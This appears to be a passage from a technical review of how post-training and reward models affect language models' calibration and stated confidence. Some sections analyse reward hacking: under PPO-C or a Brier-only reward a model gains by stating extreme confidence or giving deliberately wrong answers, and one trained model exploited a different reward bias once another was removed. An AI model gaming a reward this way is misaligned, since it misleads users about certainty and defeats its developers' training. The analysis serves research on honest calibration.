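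Calibration depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They also showed the models a proposed answer and measured the probability the models assigned to "True". For answers taken from the question sets, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 100%, where it was overconfident. For answers the models had written themselves, calibration was poor without examples in the prompt, with probabilities typically near 50%, but reasonably good with 20 examples.

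Pretraining can therefore produce token probabilities that are strong evidence of which answers are right. These results don't show that the same models could have written well-calibrated probabilities in their answers.

### Token probabilities after human feedback

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a similar test of one model before and after post-training. For a subset of MMLU, OpenAI plotted the token probabilities of A, B, C and D against how often each was correct. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was much less so. Both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried, so GPT-4 had not become worse at answering.

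The plot does not show what GPT-4 would have said if someone had asked how sure it was. Suppose the information in the network gives "yes" an 80% chance of being right and "no" a 20% chance. In pretraining, the logarithmic score favours a token probability near 80% for "yes", provided that the training text is right about as often. Post-training rewards the answer that the model gives. If the model writes "yes" with probability s and earns one point for a right answer, it can expect

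0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

points. That is 0.68 points if s is 80% and 0.80 if the model always writes "yes". Training therefore pushes the token probability of "yes" toward 100%, although "yes" is right only 80% of the time. On OpenAI's plot this would look like overconfidence, but the user gets more right answers, and the model could still reply "80%" when asked for its confidence.

A model can therefore have extreme token probabilities without having lost any information, but GPT-4 may still have lost some. Kadavath and colleagues provide some evidence on this point from a quick experiment with RLHF models, whose token probabilities were also far too extreme. They divided the logarithms of the probabilities by 2.5, an adjustment called temperature scaling, and converted the results back into probabilities that add up to 100%. This changes 99% and 1%, for example, to 86% and 14%. The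 same adjustment largely corrected calibration on three sets of questions. It could not have worked if training had pushed every probability to 0 or 100%, because that would have erased the differences between easy and hard questions. The researchers warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that this method can't correct.

### Stated confidence after human feedback

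*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared five chat models' stated confidence with their answer probabilities. Most of the models' developers did not release token probabilities, so the researchers measured agreement among ten samples per question instead. They tested the models on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science questions (SciQ) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the ECE of both measures.

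| | TriviaQA: samples | TriviaQA: stated | SciQ: samples | SciQ: stated | TruthfulQA: samples | TruthfulQA: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

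Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but on TruthfulQA it was still very poorly calibrated. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped on the harder sets. It reduced GPT-4's ECE from 0.201 to 0.056 on SciQ and from 0.350 to 0.198 on TruthfulQA. Asking the models to reason step by step before stating a confidence did not help.

Part of the error came from how the models used the scale. In one version of the test, GPT-4 chose from phrases such as "likely", and the researchers converted each phrase to a number using a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.241. When the researchers instead set each number to GPT-4's accuracy when it used that phrase on other questions, ECE fell to 0.082.

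These results are compatible with OpenAI's plot. OpenAI compared token probabilities before and after post-training, whereas Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in post-trained models. If post-training makes a model give the same answer nearly every time, agreement among samples will be close to 100% even for answers that are often wrong, and a stated number can easily be better calibrated than that. Neither study measured how post-training changes stated confidence. *OptimismBench* allows that comparison because it includes base and chat models, but their errors moved in opposite directions for Qwen and Llama.

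### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a program marking the answers. The model writes eight answers to each problem. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with no term for confidence. GRPO converts each reward to a score by subtracting the average of the eight rewards and dividing by their standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable.

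During training, the model's average confidence on problems from a US mathematics competition rose from about 88% to above 98%. The next table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy differs between the two measures of confidence, presumably because asking for a number changes the prompt.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based confidence, before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
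| Token-based confidence, after training | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after training | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE improved for both measures, because accuracy rose by 11 points and confidence rose by less. But the AUC of the stated numbers, which measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, fell on all five sets, to an average barely above chance.

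Ma and colleagues conclude that the training makes overconfidence worse, based on a measure that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token-based confidence, though it fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. Their formula for it adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so the result can't be larger than ECE, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248 in the table. Perhaps they averaged over the overconfident answers alone, in which case the figure could rise even if overconfidence over all the answers fell.

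The loss of discrimination may also be limited to mathematics. On three sets of programming problems, AUC rose after the same kind of training, from 0.634 to 0.693 on one of them.

The researchers also claim to prove that rewarding only correctness leads a model to put all its probability on a single response, but their proof shows only that such a model would earn the highest possible reward. If a problem has two correct solutions, a model that writes each of them half the time is also always right and earns the same reward, so the reward allows extreme token probabilities without requiring them.

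Some current models with extensive post-training are well calibrated, such as GPT-6 Astra in the forecasting test by Wang and colleagues. Post-training therefore doesn't always cause overconfidence, although a developer may have added corrections that outsiders don't know about.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which each layer reads and adds to. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, searched this space for information about accuracy. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with questions from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

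They first had each model answer every question 50 times, with no mention of confidence, and recorded the share of right answers. They also saved the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then fitted a probe, a linear regression that predicts the share of right answers from these activations. The regression's weights define a direction along which predicted accuracy rises. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy.

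In a separate prompt, the models rated their confidence without solving the problem, and a second probe predicted the stated number. The researchers compared the two probes' directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen, the cosine was below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the network contains good information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating confidence.

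A cosine near 0 is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in so many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also make similar predictions if the activations they use are correlated. The researchers therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and trained a new probe to predict stated confidence. It kept 96 to 99% of the original probe's predictive power. In the reverse test, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96%. Information about accuracy and information about stated confidence seem largely but not completely separate.

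The researchers also ran a test whose result is harder to interpret. They took the difference between average activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine between these two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem. The prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had started to reason. The difference must therefore come from the instructions, though the researchers call it "reasoning contamination".

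### Changing the stated number from inside

To test whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes, Miao and Ungar asked the model for its confidence on the same questions under 11 sets of instructions. One told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, and another told it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activations of low-confidence replies from those of high-confidence replies, then averaged the differences over all questions. Steering means adding a multiple of this average to the activations while the model writes.

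Steering moved the average stated confidence of the base Llama model on MATH from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on the multiple. A direction calculated from MATH also worked on the other three sets of questions. The direction influences the stated number, but it comes from replies to instructions to be cautious or confident, so it may partly represent following those instructions.

The researchers then combined the two methods. For each question, they took a target from the accuracy probe and corrected it using questions with known answers. They then chose the amount of steering that should make the model state the corrected target, generated 50 confidence ratings and averaged them. On MATH, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

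The improvement depends on the probe, which supplies a corrected estimate before any steering. A developer could show that estimate to the user directly. Steering makes the model write a similar number, but this doesn't show that the model has begun to use its own information about accuracy. A single rating shown to a user would also contain more random error than an average of 50.

The probe may measure how hard a question is in general instead of whether the model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues raised the same problem in 2022 about models trained to predict which questions they could answer. They compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, and each predicted its own success only slightly better than it predicted the other's. A probe that reads activations before the model has answered could likewise rely mainly on signs of difficulty, such as the topic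 of a mathematics problem.

The study also allows a rough comparison of stated confidence before and after post-training, which seems to have raised it in two of the three model families. Without steering, stated confidence averaged about 88% in the chat versions of Qwen and Llama. In the base version of Qwen, it was between 59 and 67%, depending on the questions. For the base version of Llama on MMLU, one table gives 48.5% and another gives 18.7%, although neither involves steering. Both figures are far below 88%. In Mistral's chat version, stated confidence was 63%, about the same as in its base version on some of the tests. Whether post-training made calibration worse also depends on how much accuracy changed.

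### Components that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the parts of the network that produce high confidence ratings. They studied two chat models with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on MMLU and two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

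To measure confidence before the model wrote a number, the researchers used logits, the scores that a network gives every possible next token and converts into probabilities. They subtracted the average logit for low ratings, such as 10 and 20, from the average for high ratings, such as 80 and 90. Changes in this difference correlated with changes in the stated number, with coefficients of 0.73 to 0.82.

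They then replaced the model's wrong answers in the conversation with the correct ones, leaving everything else the same, and kept the cases in which the swap greatly reduced the preference for high ratings. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the reduction by multiplying the change in the signal along that connection by the sensitivity of the logit difference to the signal.

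Removing the top 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections (fewer than 1%) eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high ratings in the four cases tested. The most important components were mainly in the middle and later layers. Eight of Qwen's top ten components were the same for all three sets of questions, as were seven of Llama's.

The effect did not depend on substituting the correct answer. In a control with Qwen on PopQA, replacing the model's wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer reduced the preference for high ratings by 7.7, compared with 8.5 for the correct answer. An unrelated answer of similar length reduced it by 8.7. The components seem to raise confidence in the answer the model originally gave, whether or not it is right. This fits Kim and Kang's finding that models rate their own earlier wrong answers higher than other models' wrong answers.

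To reduce overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues changed the activations of the top ten components while the model rated its answer. They either replaced them with a fixed average or subtracted part of the difference in activations between the original and altered conversations. The table shows the lowest ECE they achieved, with the best method and strength for each case. The last column shows results for Platt scaling, a simple correction that doesn't change the network. It fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the chance of being right. The researchers fitted the curve on half of the questions and tested it on the other half.

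| | Original ECE | Best internal change | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Platt scaling did better in all four cases. The researchers say they did not set out to beat such methods, and that the improvement is further evidence that these components cause overconfidence.

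A lower ECE did not always come with a better (lower) Brier score. For Llama on PopQA, the setting with the lowest ECE had a Brier score of 0.161, while a setting with an ECE of 0.063 scored 0.146. The first setting separated right answers from wrong ones less well, despite its better calibration. Qwen answered about 21% of the NQOpen questions correctly, so stating 21% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.165. The best internal change gave 0.159, only slightly better. Much of the improvement may therefore come from lowering all the ratings rather than from identifying the wrong answers.

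The components also explain only one kind of error. In some cases, substituting the correct answer raised the preference for high ratings, and the ten most important components were entirely different. Rewording the confidence question changed two to four of the top ten. A check on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave similar results, but all the models in both internal studies are small by current standards. Since Zhao and colleagues tested only chat models, their results can't show whether these components already raised confidence before post-training.

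## Reward models that favour confident answers, and attempts to repair them

If post-training raises stated confidence, the reward model may be the cause. It learns from labelers, who often can't tell whether an answer is right but can see how confident it sounds.

### Preferences against expressions of uncertainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 questions from MMLU to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. When the prompt contained only the question, 5% of the answers included an expression of certainty or uncertainty. When the prompt also asked for such an expression, 65% included one. Across all the other prompts they tried, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed uncertainty. Answers were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% of the time when they expressed uncertainty.

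The researchers then looked for the cause in base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and preference data. They concluded that RLHF was a key contributor and that the people who labelled the preference data were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

This preference may be partly reasonable. Hedged answers in the MMLU test were wrong more often than confident ones. If the same was true of the answers that labelers compared, a labeler who always picked the better answer would usually have picked the one without the hedge. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to treat a hedge as a sign of a worse answer. But when two answers differ only in the hedge, the reward model rewards the language model for dropping it without improving the answer.

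Most readers take an answer without a hedge to be a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an assistant's answers to questions about capital cities. The participants relied on the assistant nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, such as "The answer is", about as often as when it expressed certainty. A reward model that favours plain answers therefore favours answers that sound confident, even if they state no probabilities.

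### The same answer with a high or a low number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of stated confidence from the effect of quality by keeping each answer fixed and changing only the confidence. They used RewardBench, a test for reward models in which each prompt comes with a better answer, called "chosen", and a worse one, called "rejected". They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10 and appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. High ratings were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ratings from 0 to 3.

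The reward models gave the same answer a higher score when it carried a high confidence rating, whether it was a chosen or a rejected answer. When the researchers put the high rating on the rejected answer and the low rating on the chosen one, reward models that normally scored the better answer higher gave the worse one the higher score much more often. Removing the instruction that explained the scale weakened the bias towards high ratings but did not eliminate it.

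A reward model should favour high confidence on chosen answers, so the problem is favouring it on rejected answers too. But rejected answers aren't necessarily wrong. One in the test gives sensible advice on detailing a car, including washing, waxing and vacuuming. The instruction asked for confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness", and a rating of 9 would not be clearly too high for that answer.

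Leng and colleagues also compared stated confidence before and after preference training, using two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuned versions spread their ratings over much of the scale, while the versions that then received preference training gave mostly high ratings. This comparison is more direct evidence about stated confidence than OpenAI's plot of token probabilities.

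### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs for RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. One of them, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers took pairs of answers from twelve public preference datasets and, where the datasets included quality scores, kept pairs with a large difference in quality. They made two copies of every answer, one with a random high rating and one with a random low rating. They then trained the reward model on the loss

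loss = −log σ(reward of chosen answer with high rating − reward of chosen answer with low rating) − log σ(reward of rejected answer with low rating − reward of rejected answer with high rating).

Both terms have the same form as the ordinary preference loss. They train the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Because the labels come from existing preferences, nobody has to check whether an answer is correct.

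This loss teaches the reward model which of two ratings is better, but it sets no correct level of confidence. Suppose the reward model can't tell the answers of a certain kind apart, and labelers chose a fraction q of them. Let d be the extra reward that such an answer gets for a high rating instead of a low one. The expected loss is

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d),

which is smallest when σ(d) = q. For q = 0.6 the best d is 0.41, and for q = 0.95 it is 2.94. The size of d therefore contains information about q, because this loss is a logarithmic score. But d is positive in both cases, so a language model that maximises its reward should give a high rating in both cases.

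The loss also can't teach the difference between a 7 and a 10, because the researchers drew the high ratings at random, and the loss never uses ratings from 4 to 6. Even a perfect estimate of q would only measure how likely labelers are to prefer the answer to some alternative, which can differ greatly from how likely the answer is to be correct. The advice about the car would be treated as deserving low confidence only because another answer was better.

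### PPO-C: adjusting the reward during training

PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. A program removes the confidence rating from the answer before the reward model scores it, so the rating can't influence the score directly. The program then calculates

reward = r + w × (r − running average) × (s − 0.5),

where r is the score of the answer alone, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the running average covers recent scores. The main experiments use w = 2. An answer that scores above the running average earns more with high stated confidence, and an answer that scores below it earns more with low stated confidence.

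The formula is linear in s, with slope w × (r − running average). A sloping straight line is highest at one end of the scale, so the best confidence to state is always 0 or 1. This holds even when the language model can't be sure how its answer will score, because the expected reward is also linear in s. Suppose the running average is 1, and an answer has an 80% chance of scoring 2 and a 20% chance of scoring 0.

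| Stated confidence | Reward if the answer scores 2 | Reward if it scores 0 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.20 |
| 80% | 2.6 | −0.6 | 1.96 |
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The model gets a higher reward for stating 100% than for stating 80%, so PPO-C is not a proper scoring rule. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, the running average is 0.5 and w is 2, the term that PPO-C adds is exactly 0.5 − |s − y|, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This term penalises the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is an improper rule that encourages exaggeration. Rewards based on the Brier score avoid this problem.

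The bottom row of the table shows a side effect of setting w to 2. When the stated confidence is 0, the formula gives the running average, whatever the answer's score. A language model can therefore get an average reward for a terrible answer by stating zero confidence in it, which weakens the incentive to write a better one.

The comparison with a running average causes another difficulty. Preference training compares answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that it therefore determines rewards only up to a constant that may differ between prompts. An answer may score above the running average because of its prompt rather than its quality, and PPO-C would then still reward high confidence.

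These arguments describe where training would lead if it continued until the reward was as high as possible. In practice, training stops earlier, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how much the language model changes. A model trained with PPO-C can therefore still state intermediate numbers, and its calibration depends on how far training has gone.

### Results of the two repairs

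The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on six question sets, with and without reasoning before the answer. The table shows some results for Llama without reasoning. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. For the run in the third row, the researchers used the unrepaired reward model but added a request for a confidence rating to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. The ordinary PPO run in the second row had no such requests.

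| | CommonsenseQA: ECE | AUC | Accuracy | GSM8K: ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, before PPO | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% | 0.861 | 0.518 | 12.2% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% | 0.884 | 0.502 | 11.0% |
| Ordinary reward model, with confidence requests | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% | 0.895 | 0.500 | 10.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% | 0.839 | 0.570 | 11.9% |
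| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% | 0.803 | 0.534 | 10.5% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse than it was after fine-tuning. In their own results, however, Llama's calibration mostly improved, with ECE falling in 9 of the 12 combinations of question set and prompt. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by almost 5 points, enough to reduce ECE even if stated confidence rose slightly. Mistral's ECE rose in five of the six combinations involving GSM8K, SciQ and CommonsenseQA, but never by more than 0.014.

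The third row is better evidence that the reward model can cause overconfidence. On GSM8K, that model's ECE and accuracy add up to 1, and its AUC is 0.5. A model that rated every answer 10 out of 10 would produce exactly these figures. On CommonsenseQA, ECE and accuracy add up to 0.997. The ordinary PPO run probably did less damage because its training prompts didn't ask for ratings, so the reward model had few chances to reward high ones.

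Both repairs reduced ECE on CommonsenseQA, and PPO-C removed most of the error, but neither improved discrimination there. PPO-M raised Llama's AUC above that of ordinary PPO on three of the six question sets, and PPO-C raised it on four, again without reasoning. Most AUC values stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. The highest for either repair was about 0.70, for Mistral with PPO-C on SciQ after reasoning.

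On GSM8K, ECE stayed near 0.8. If the PPO-C model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives about 91% on GSM8K, where a tenth of its answers were right, and about 82% on CommonsenseQA, where three quarters were right. By this estimate, the model was more confident on GSM8K even though it found that set much harder. Reasoning before answering helped far more than either repair did, mainly by making more answers correct. With reasoning, ordinary PPO reached 74% accuracy on GSM8K with an ECE of 0.257, and PPO-C reached 76% with an ECE of 0.155.

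The repairs seem to have lowered confidence ratings in general more than they made the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, the model trained with ordinary PPO tended to give ratings of 10. The model trained with PPO-M tended to give 9, although fewer than half of its answers were right.

A general reduction in confidence suits some question sets better than others. When the researchers raised w from 0.5 to 1 and then to 2, Llama's ECE on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.155 to 0.115 and then to 0.046. On SciQ, it fell from 0.070 to 0.009 but then rose to 0.032, perhaps because the model had become underconfident on these easier questions.

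Raising w from 0.5 to 2 also slightly reduced the model's scores on two tests of general ability, from 8.03 to 7.87 on MT-Bench and from 14.7 to 13.7 on Arena-Hard. Ordinary PPO scored 8.00 and 14.6, and PPO-M scored 8.05 and 14.1, so neither repair reduced general ability much.

Small changes to the method could remove the benefit. Using PPO-M and PPO-C together gave an ECE of 0.177 on CommonsenseQA, about the same as ordinary PPO. Adding the ordinary preference loss when retraining the reward model for PPO-M gave 0.229, which is worse. The researchers report a single figure for each setting, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

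### A version without a separate reward model

The same idea works with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO defines an implicit reward from the language model's own probabilities:

implicit reward = β × log(probability of the answer under the trained model ÷ its probability under a reference model),

where β is a constant and the reference model is usually the fine-tuned model from which training began. Leng and colleagues added the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the usual DPO loss and called the result CDPO. They started from a Mistral model that had already been through DPO. For comparison, they gave the same model more ordinary DPO training on the same pairs, without confidence ratings.

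| | TruthfulQA: ECE | AUC | SciQ: ECE | AUC | GSM8K with reasoning: ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.291 | 0.573 | 0.085 | 0.581 | 0.418 | 0.525 |
| More ordinary DPO | 0.212 | 0.567 | 0.015 | 0.522 | 0.346 | 0.595 |
| CDPO | 0.104 | 0.623 | 0.097 | 0.724 | 0.189 | 0.718 |

The extra training data alone accounts for part of the reduction in ECE, but the confidence terms also improved discrimination, by more than the PPO repairs usually did. Leng and colleagues write that CDPO lowered ECE on all six question sets, although their table shows a small increase on SciQ. The model got 89% of the SciQ questions right, so it had probably become underconfident.

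Even so, CDPO's ratings on SciQ may be more useful than those of the model with an ECE of 0.015, because a correction table can remove a general tendency toward low ratings but can't improve discrimination.

### Hedged answers in five reward models

Most answers contain no confidence rating, so the preference for high ratings might result from the unusual format. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests ordinary hedges instead. It compares "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer. The questions come from MMLU, BigBench, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and PlausibleQA, whose wrong answers are chosen to be believable.

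Four of their five reward models are recent. Three belong to the Skywork series, one of which led the ranking on RewardBench 2 (the successor to RewardBench), and another comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older model from 2023, built on a smaller network called DeBERTa. For a reward model that is competent at the task, the researchers propose this ideal ranking:

correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain.

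The reward models' accuracy, meaning the share of comparisons in which they scored the correct answer above a wrong one, fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when researchers hedged the correct answer and left the wrong one plain. On GSM8K, the leading Skywork model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one in only 26.5% of cases. When both answers were wrong and differed only in the hedge, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases.

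Fein and colleagues write that all the models score unhedged wrong answers above hedged ones, but their detailed results contain an exception. On PlausibleQA, the Allen Institute's model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. The bias can therefore depend on the questions as well as on the reward model.

Even a reward model that followed the ideal ranking would not determine when a language model should hedge. Suppose that hedging reduces the reward of a correct answer by a and raises the reward of a wrong one by b. A language model with probability q of being right gains from hedging if

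(1 − q) × b > q × a, that is, if q < b ÷ (a + b).

If a and b are equal, the model should hedge when its chance of being right is below 50%. If b is three times a, it should hedge below 75%. The ranking is consistent with both thresholds, so it has the same limitation as PPO-M. It still improves on a reward model that penalises hedges on right and wrong answers alike, because under that model hedging never raises the expected reward.

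### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues repair the reward models without retraining them. They record the activations in the last layer, at the end of each answer, for hedged and plain versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, which they scale to length 1. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, they replace its activations h with

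h − (p · h) p,

where p · h measures how far the activations extend in the hedging direction. The reward model then calculates its score from what remains.

In the usual design, the reward is a weighted sum of these activations. The average difference between hedged and plain answers lies entirely along p, so removing p gives the two groups the same average reward on the examples from which the researchers calculated p. The penalty for hedging should therefore shrink on similar questions, and the table shows that it did. The table also shows accuracy on RewardBench 2, where most answers look quite different from those examples.

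| | Accuracy lost by hedging, before | After | RewardBench 2 accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 points | 26.4% | 24.2% |

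Accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed for the four newer models. The researchers' formal test rules out only a loss of 5 points or more, which is a wide margin because the top five models on the benchmark are within about 5 points of one another.

The repair changed the reward model's preferred answer in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer in these cases expressed, from 1 to 10. The average was 2.40 for the answers preferred before the repair and 3.29 for those preferred after it. The repair thus had the intended effect on unfamiliar answers, though the difference is modest.

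The repaired reward models were not indifferent to hedging. On MMLU questions where the leading Skywork model ranked the answers correctly when neither was hedged, the repair reduced how often it preferred the plain version of the correct answer to the hedged version from 99.7% to 65.4%. On questions that it ranked wrongly, the rate fell from 98.6% to 33.7%. The general penalty for hedging had hidden this useful difference between the two groups of questions.

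The repair also moved the reward model further from the ideal ranking in one respect. Under that ranking, the plain version of a correct answer should always score at least as high as the hedged version, so 99.7% was closer to the ideal than 65.4%. Preferring hedged correct answers on questions that the reward model gets wrong also violates the ranking, but Fein and colleagues count this as an improvement because the hedge matches the reward model's own uncertainty. However, a hedge should express the uncertainty of the language model that wrote the answer. If the language model is more accurate on a subject than the reward model, this reward could train it to hedge answers that warrant confidence.

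In a related test, the researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers. They measured the rank correlation between the label that a reward model scored highest and whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. Removing the directions for the three labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one based on Llama. Removing only half of the component along each direction left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength of the repair for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

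### Whether the effects carry over to training

None of these results comes from a language model trained with a repaired reward model. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how far language models acquire such biases during RLHF. Their closest test was to have reward models pick the best of 64 answers, which they did only with a similar repair for length bias. Leng and colleagues, by contrast, trained language models with the reward models they had repaired for PPO-M.

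Accuracy on RewardBench 2 can't replace such training, because it depends only on which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the difference. For one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction reduced the average difference in reward between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2, although accuracy hardly changed. Dividing every reward by four would have the same effect on the best policy as quadrupling the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A developer who used the repaired reward model with the old settings might therefore get a language model that had learned less overall, including less of the behaviour the developer wanted.

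Benchmarks also use a fixed set of answers, whereas a language model in training produces new ones and moves toward whatever the repaired reward model scores highly. Lamparth and colleagues, whose two lead authors also led the study of the five reward models, argue that benchmarks therefore can't show that a repair has worked. The language model may exploit some other bias instead.

They showed this by training Llama 3.2 3B with the leading Skywork reward model. When they subtracted a penalty for long answers from the reward, the answers became shorter, but the language model also stated higher confidence. Its accuracy fell on TriviaQA and did not change on MMLU.

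Without the length penalty, the language model's stated confidence did not change, even though the same reward model's accuracy had fallen by 27 points when Fein and colleagues hedged the correct answers. A strong bias against hedging in a reward model therefore doesn't always make the trained language model more confident. Similarly, when Leng and colleagues trained models with ordinary PPO, confidence ratings rose to the top of the scale only if the training prompts included requests for them. The unchanged confidence without the length penalty also complicates the argument over where to correct overconfidence, because a developer who tested only the reward model would have expected confidence to rise.

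## Training models to state calibrated or coherent probabilities

When a question has a known answer, developers can score a model's stated probability against that answer instead of relying on a reward model. They can also reward a model for stating probabilities that are consistent with one another, which requires no known answers. Under either kind of reward, the highest-scoring behavior can be one that no developer would want, so it helps to work out what that behavior is before looking at the experiments.

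### Which rewards make honesty the best policy

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, given the information the model has, and let q be the probability the model states. Honesty here means q = p. The model chooses both the answer and q, so a good reward must favour both the answer with the highest p and an honest q.

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is p, the probability that the answer is right. This reward favours the most likely answer but doesn't depend on q, the probability the model states.

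If the reward is only the Brier penalty, the expected reward is

−(p − q)² − p(1 − p).

For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated probability q equals the probability p that the answer is correct, where the reward is −p(1 − p). But the model can also change the answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stated at 60%, earns −0.24 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated at 0%, earns 0. A model can almost always produce such a wrong answer, for example by naming a fruit when someone asks for a year.

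Adding the two rewards solves the problem. The expected reward becomes

p − p(1 − p) − (p − q)² = p² − (p − q)².

When the stated probability q equals the answer's true chance p of being right, the expected reward is p². This rises with p, so the best policy is to give the most likely answer and state its true chance of being right.

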